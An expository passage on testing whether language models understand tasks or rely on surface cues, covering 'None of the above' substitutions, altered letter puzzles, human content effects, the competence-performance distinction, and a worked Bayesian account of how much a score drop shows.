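The score doubled on questions where "None of the above" was right and barely changed on ordinary questions. This suggests that the model already had the knowledge to answer many of the changed questions and mainly learned when to choose the new option. It didn't learn this perfectly, since it did worse when the option was wrong. But part of that drop came from losing an undeserved advantage, because a model that never chooses "None of the above" has only three options to guess from when that option is wrong.

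The training also carried over to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The score rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when "None of the above" was right and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when that option was wrong.

These results suggest that much of the drop in the older and smaller models occurs because they avoid choosing "none of the other answers". A large drop is weak evidence of memorisation when training on the format can remove so much of the drop. But the results don't show that the original scores reflected understanding, because a model can know a fact by rote and also be bad at saying that no other option is right.

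If every changed question has the same right answer, a model can also score 100% by always choosing it. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how conversations develop, checks for this. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose "None of the above" in 53% to 99% of the cases where it was right, and about a tenth as often where it was wrong. Confusion is therefore a poor explanation for those models' high scores.

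### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on the medical test. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) made the same change to 300 questions from MedQA and 200 from MedMCQA, another medical benchmark.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% → 84.3% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% → 85.7% | 90.0% → 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.0% → 90.7% | 86.5% → 69.5% |
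| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.3% → 92.3% | 87.5% → 75.0% |

The drops on MedQA range from 1 to 11 points, compared with 9 to 38 in Bedi and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from Afrasyab's prompt rather than better models, because it told the models that one option said the answer was missing or the information insufficient, and that they should pick it if appropriate. The study doesn't report that a clinician checked the changed questions, so some of the apparent errors, especially on MedMCQA, could be reasonable answers.

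GPT-6 Sol still has some trouble with "None of the above". *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested it on MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions that all include the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The model got 94.6% of questions right when the answer was an ordinary option, but only 73.9% of the 115 questions where the answer was "None of the above". The two scores come from different questions, so the gap of about 21 points does not measure only the effect of replacing the right option.

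The other options also affect the difficulty. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities for listed options instead of writing text, and other decision models. When the other options were random wrong ones, the models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. When they were the plausible wrong ones from the original examples, the models chose it 79% to 88% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions and only 7% to 37% of the time on European human-rights cases.

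In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, rewrite questions so that "none of the above" became the right answer. Each model then answered its own rewritten questions. The average score was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some failures may be due to bad rewriting, since a model could have left a correct option in the list.

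In the most informative recent test, *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the right option from MMLU-Pro maths questions and let models abstain. They left out questions where a remaining option might still be correct. GPT-5 answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly and abstained on 88.4% of the changed ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 96.7% and 79.3%.

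Kim and Jung also varied the instructions on questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. When the prompt said only that a wrong answer would lose a point and abstaining would lose nothing, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of these questions. When the prompt also told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid, the rate fell to 9.1%. The added instruction didn't teach the model any mathematics, so about 70% of those failures came from how the model understood the task. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect.

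Even with the clearer instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4%. These errors were more common outside mathematics. In a set of 340 questions from various MMLU subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics.

In some of the remaining failures, the model may have needed the right option to find the answer, for instance to work backwards from the list or to detect an error when its result wasn't there. Kim and Jung did not also ask the questions without options, as Song and colleagues had, so their results can't show how common this was.

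## From a lower score to a verdict on understanding: the argument step by step

Most cue-removal studies move from a lower score to a conclusion about how the model had been getting its answers. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The changed test sets the same task as the original.
2. The change removes the surface cue and nothing else that affects the score.
3. Whoever understands the task would score the same on both versions.
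4. The drop is real, and not an accident of sampling or marking.

If all four premises hold, understanding can't explain the correct answers that the model lost when the cue was removed, so the model must have relied on the cue. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) state the third premise in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They expect a solver that reasons robustly to do about as well on altered problems as on the originals, and one that uses shortcuts to do much worse.

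The conclusion covers only the answers lost when the cue is removed. A model that falls from 90% to 70% still gets 70% right, and the argument gives no reason to discount those answers.

### The task, the cue and the drop

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on letter puzzles. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The altered puzzles come with a made-up alphabet in which some letters have moved. If e and m have changed places, for example, a b c d becomes a b c m, and i j k l becomes i j k e.

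It is debatable whether a problem is still the same task when it uses a made-up alphabet. The rule is the same, but people who know the ordinary alphabet can recall that m follows l, while in the made-up one they have to look up the next letter. Researchers can prove that a renamed version is equivalent to the original only for planning problems. In some other tests, the task clearly changes. For example, renaming Ross in a scene from *Friends* hides facts that the question depends on.

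Removing only the cue is difficult too. Lewis and Mitchell also tested people and models on grids of digits with one entry missing, and changed the grids in two ways. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to people or models. Moving the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place didn't affect people but sharply lowered the models' scores. This may be because, when the gap comes last, a language model only has to continue the text, as it was trained to do. If the researchers had made both changes at once, they could easily have blamed the unfamiliar symbols for the drop.

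The arithmetic tests showed how larger numbers and a small set of original problems can cast doubt on an apparently solid drop in score. Choosing the questions badly can also create a drop. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and researchers keep only the 80 or so that it solved, giving it a score of 100%. If they ask the same 80 again without changing a word, it will solve about 64, so its score will fall by about 20 points even though no cues were removed. Running the unchanged questions a second time guards against this mistake.

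### People and unfamiliar content

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because people who seem to understand a task often do worse when its content is unfamiliar. The best-known evidence comes from a card task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s.

Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. In a familiar version, each card stands for a person, with their drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older.

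| Letter version | Drinking version | Turn it over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Beer | Yes | The number or age on the back could break the rule |
| F | Soda | No | The rule doesn't apply to this card |
| 3 | 25 | No | Nothing on the back could break the rule |
| 7 | 16 | Yes | A D or a beer on the back would break the rule |

Most people correctly choose D, but are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. Many more people solve the drinking version, although the two have the same logical form. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on abstract versions, which probably doesn't mean that they don't understand the word "if".

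People reason better when the subject matter is familiar or believable, which psychologists call a content effect. It also appears in syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, the premises that all students read and that some people who read are professors do not imply that some students are professors. People are much more likely to accept an argument with the same faulty form if it concludes that some students write essays. In an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

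Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared people and language models on such tasks in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, a study they first posted in 2022. They wrote new problems so that models could not recall published ones. On syllogisms, people and all the models in the main comparison were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

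In the card task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People as a whole did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. The large models generally did better than people, and two of them beat chance even with arbitrary rules.

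If a language model solved the drinking version and failed the letter version, the four-premise argument would imply that it had relied on familiar words. The same argument would apply to the mathematicians. We could accept that they don't understand conditional rules, or we could deny that the two versions set the same task, since one involves finding who might be breaking a rule and the other involves testing whether a rule is true. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and depend on content, in both people and models. This seems the most plausible reading, because content effects appear in many tasks besides Wason's.

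Some evidence from inside language models supports the same view. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi found in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* that models represent an argument's validity and the plausibility of its content in closely aligned ways. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which models had learned reasoning mechanisms that did not depend on content but were entangled with knowledge of the world. A model can therefore have a general method and still do worse when the content is strange.

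However, how much a drop shows depends on how hard the task is. When Lampinen and colleagues tested very easy inferences, such as concluding that seas are smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no clear effect on accuracy for people or models. The third premise is therefore close to true for easy tasks, and a large drop on an easy task is stronger evidence than one on a hard task. In Lewis and Mitchell's simplest letter puzzles, people stayed accurate with made-up alphabets while the GPT models did much worse. On the more complex puzzles, both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, so the drop was smaller.

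### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, and performance is how well someone does it on a particular occasion. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of nerves.

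Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily discounting a model's successes but treating its failures as proof that it lacks the ability. With people, researchers credit the successes and excuse the failures. Unless there is a good reason for the difference, Millière and Rathkopf suspect a bias in favour of humans.

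Auxiliary demands are one reason a capable model may fail. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured their effect on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by testing each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding version, the researchers only checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

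For grammar, the demanding version asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, while the less demanding version compared the probabilities the model gave to each sentence. Models generally did worse on the demanding versions, but the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. The link with size was statistically significant for number puzzles, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, on number puzzles and word prediction, and it did well on the less demanding versions earlier than on the demanding ones.

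Guessing may account for part of the gap on the coat problems. A model that guesses will pick the right one of two answers about half the time, but it will almost never write that answer without being shown the options. This problem doesn't affect the grammar results, because guessing scores 50% in both versions.

These results matter for cue-removal tests because many of the models used in those tests are small. One is Phi-2, whose score no longer dropped on new arithmetic problems when it could write programs. An unfamiliar format is a weaker explanation for a very large model's low score, though Hu and Frank tested no model above 70 billion parameters.

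In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) warned against drawing conclusions from a model's answers to questions about language. A model may give "are" a high probability after "The keys to the cabinet", yet do worse when a prompt asks which word comes next. A wrong answer is therefore not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. Companies often restrict access to their commercial models' probabilities, so outsiders can't always check them.

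A model may also fail because it has too little opportunity to compute, as a person might fail at a sum without pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone putting glow sticks into jars who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars". After more rounds, with the same question and the same stored knowledge, it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks".

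Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. In grokking, for example, memorised answers can cause mistakes on new sums for a while after a network has developed a general method.

### The dispute over the made-up alphabet

The verdict on the letter puzzles can depend heavily on whether they make an auxiliary demand. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's experiment. They argued that the made-up alphabet requires a model to count positions in a list, which language models do badly. If so, a low score would show a problem with counting rather than with analogies.

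To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used mainly to find the positions of letters. GPT-4 with code did about as well as people on 120 puzzles, with no significant difference (p = 0.496). GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people.

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their access to code. The researchers told the plain version to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning. Either difference could have raised the score. Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether their models could name the letter before or after another in a made-up alphabet, and the models usually could. This is evidence against the counting explanation for puzzles that only need the next letter, although a model that can do a step on its own may still fail at it within a larger problem.

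Even so, the experiment shows that GPT-4 could do better than its low score. This is good evidence against the claim that the model could not solve such analogies, but weaker evidence about which obstacle lowered its score.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair in the other direction. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on grammar in complicated nested sentences. But the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the test items. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

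Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, adds that critics sometimes compare models with an inflated picture of human ability, expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while ignoring people's mistakes. Perfect consistency on renamed arithmetic problems is an inflated standard of this kind, unless someone has shown that people meet it.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the tendency to dismiss a model's method because it differs from a human one. A network that has learned a general way to add can add, even if its method is strange.

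### Taking failures at face value

There is a serious case for treating a model's failures as evidence of what it lacks. In lecture slides, the linguist Katzir (2026) makes an architectural argument based on the distinction between competence (knowledge) and performance (behaviour). People often misread sentences such as "The boy the teacher the parents liked praised left" because they run out of working memory. With more time, they often work out that the parents liked the teacher, the teacher praised the boy and the boy left, so they knew the grammar all along. Katzir argues that a language model has no such gap between knowledge and behaviour, so if it misreads the sentence, its competence is at fault.

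Katzir asked GPT-3.5 to think for longer about a sentence like this, and it did no better. Reasoning models have since weakened that part of the argument. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same model solved more hard maths and science problems when it could write more steps before answering. If doing better with more time is evidence of competence in people, it should be some evidence of competence in models too.

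Katzir's objection still holds against untested excuses. As Millière and Buckner point out, a claim that some outside factor spoiled a performance needs independent support. Otherwise a defender could explain away any failure. Psychologists can test such claims in people by varying the time allowed or the load on memory and seeing whether mistakes disappear. Likewise, someone who blames strange names for a model's failure should show that strange names lower scores even when no useful cue is missing.

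The verdict also depends on which system is being judged. GPT-4 solved the letter puzzles with a code interpreter, but that does not mean it could solve them alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools to a notebook that a person consults regularly, which some philosophers count as part of the person's thinking. On that view, the model and its tools together can have an ability that the model alone lacks.

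The distinction may hardly matter to someone who has to use the answers. A clinic can't choose how its patients phrase their questions, and a wrong answer can harm a patient whether the model lacked the knowledge or was merely confused by the wording. Lewis and Mitchell warn that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to real tasks if performance depends so much on presentation. The clinic needs to know how often the model is right across the wordings that patients actually use, and it can measure this without assuming anything about understanding.

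But this practical argument applies only to realistic changes. A model that fails with a made-up alphabet could still be reliable for every question the clinic receives. The cause of a failure also matters to anyone who wants to fix it. For example, if a clearer instruction is enough to make a model abstain when no option is right, retraining it in mathematics would be a waste.

The size of the effect matters as well as its existence. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was a likely one, but only 13% when it was unlikely. People make similar mistakes, such as overlooking a typo in a predictable sentence, but the researchers think this gap is much too large for a system with a robust grasp of the task. They are probably right, although scores from people decoding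 the same sentences would be better evidence than a guess about how people would do.

### When the score does not drop

A score that stays the same when researchers remove some cues does not prove understanding, because the model may have been using a cue that they left in place. For instance, RoBERTa's success on inference questions with edited premises does not rule out reliance on word overlap.

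Re-identification can also keep a score steady, as it may have done when Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban under random names.

Published tests, including the altered versions, can also end up in the training data. Developers often look for copied test questions by matching strings of text, but Millière and Buckner note that this can miss simple paraphrases. A model may therefore have trained on questions very close to those in the "new" test. Training on one kind of altered question can produce an excellent score without a general method, as it did for BERT on HANS.

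Tests of whether a model can keep track of other people's beliefs show how these problems combine. In a typical story, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a green one. Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know about the move. If the cupboards have transparent doors, he can see the chocolate and will look in the green one. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories, but the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes like the transparent doors made language models much less successful.

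Millière and Buckner report Ullman's caution that even if a later model passes the altered stories too, this would not settle whether it understands beliefs. The model could have learned that the word "transparent" goes with the object's real location. When a child passes, psychologists can draw on other evidence that children develop a general ability to understand minds, but they can't simply assume that a language model has that ability.

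Success at one use of a concept doesn't guarantee success at another either. Van Duijn and colleagues cite models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but fail to apply it. Asking for a poem in that scheme would reveal this problem, which no rewording of "What is an ABAB rhyme scheme?" would detect.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a correct answer. Liu and colleagues found that, in several widely used languages, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered about a fifth of school maths problems correctly before writing any steps. The steps it wrote afterwards can't have caused those answers.

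A steady score still makes it less likely that the model relies on the removed cue. As researchers vary more features of a task, any remaining shortcut has to work in more situations, until it is hard to say how it differs from a proper method. For stronger evidence, van Duijn and colleagues recommend also looking inside the model, for instance to see whether its answer changes when researchers change its record of where Maxi thinks the chocolate is.

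### How much one drop should count

A short calculation shows why other explanations matter so much. All the probabilities in it are illustrative. Suppose that before the test it is equally likely that a model relies on a certain cue and that it does not. If it does, removing the cue lowers its score with probability 0.9. If it does not, the score drops anyway with probability 0.6, because of bad luck, flawed questions or unfamiliar wording. After a drop, the odds of reliance are

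$$\frac{P(\text{reliance} \mid \text{drop})}{P(\text{no reliance} \mid \text{drop})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5.$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean a 60% probability that the model relies on the cue. The drop has raised the estimate only ten points from an even chance, although a model that relies on the cue almost always shows a drop. If better controls reduce the chance of a drop without reliance from 0.6 to 0.2, the odds become 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to 1, and the probability of reliance rises to 82%.

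It is possible to see which control does most of the work. Suppose that luck lowers the score with probability 0.2, flawed questions with probability 0.2 and unfamiliar wording with probability 0.375, each independently of the others. Then the probability of at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.6.$$

Correcting the flawed questions alone reduces the chance of a drop in a model that doesn't rely on the cue to 0.5, which makes reliance 64% likely after a drop. Ruling out the effect of unfamiliar wording alone reduces that chance to 0.36 and makes reliance 71% likely. Doing both leaves luck as the only other cause of a drop, which reduces the chance to 0.2 and makes reliance 82% likely. The controls would also somewhat lower the 0.9 chance of a drop in a model that relies on the cue, because unfamiliar wording can hurt that model too. If that chance fell to 0.8, reliance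 would be 80% likely with both controls.

The same method gives the probability that a model relies on the cue, given that its score stays steady. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical model that often recognises the changed problem, so its score drops only half the time even if it relies on the cue.

| Test | Chance of a drop with reliance | Chance of a drop without reliance | Reliance after a drop | Reliance after no drop |
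|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Other causes controlled | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Other causes controlled, but the model often recognises the problem | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% | 38% |

A low probability of reliance is not the same as a high probability of understanding, since the model may be using some other cue.

The starting probability matters too. If reliance seemed 20% likely beforehand, an uncontrolled drop raises it to 27% and a controlled one to 53%. Repeating a weak test may not help much. Three drops, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a 50% probability to 77% if they were independent, but if the same confusing format caused all three, the second and third would add almost nothing.

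A good test therefore needs controls that make a drop unlikely without reliance on the cue, and a steady score unlikely with it:

- An expert or a program should confirm that every changed question still has the intended answer and contains the information needed to reach it. The original and changed versions should come from the same questions.
- People should take both versions, preferably with random assignment. They need comparable background knowledge and instructions. Otherwise researchers may mistake the effect of a harder format, such as "none of the above", for memorisation.
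- Researchers should make an equally strange change that leaves the cue in place, as Pfungst did when he kept the blinders on Hans but let the horse see the questioner.
- The model should get help with the format, such as a practice example, a check that it has understood the rule, or room to write out its steps. The help must not restore the cue, and the model should get the same help with the original questions.
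- There should be enough original questions to measure the drop reliably, and researchers should run them more than once.
- Before the test, researchers should work out which wrong answers the suspected cue would produce, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS.
- To catch recognition and leftover cues, researchers should use several sets of replacements, ask the model what the problem resembles, and keep some questions unpublished. They should also include questions for which the suspected shortcut gives a wrong answer.
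- With an open model, researchers can alter the internal representation of the suspected cue and see whether the answers change. This tests reliance more directly than a lower score does.
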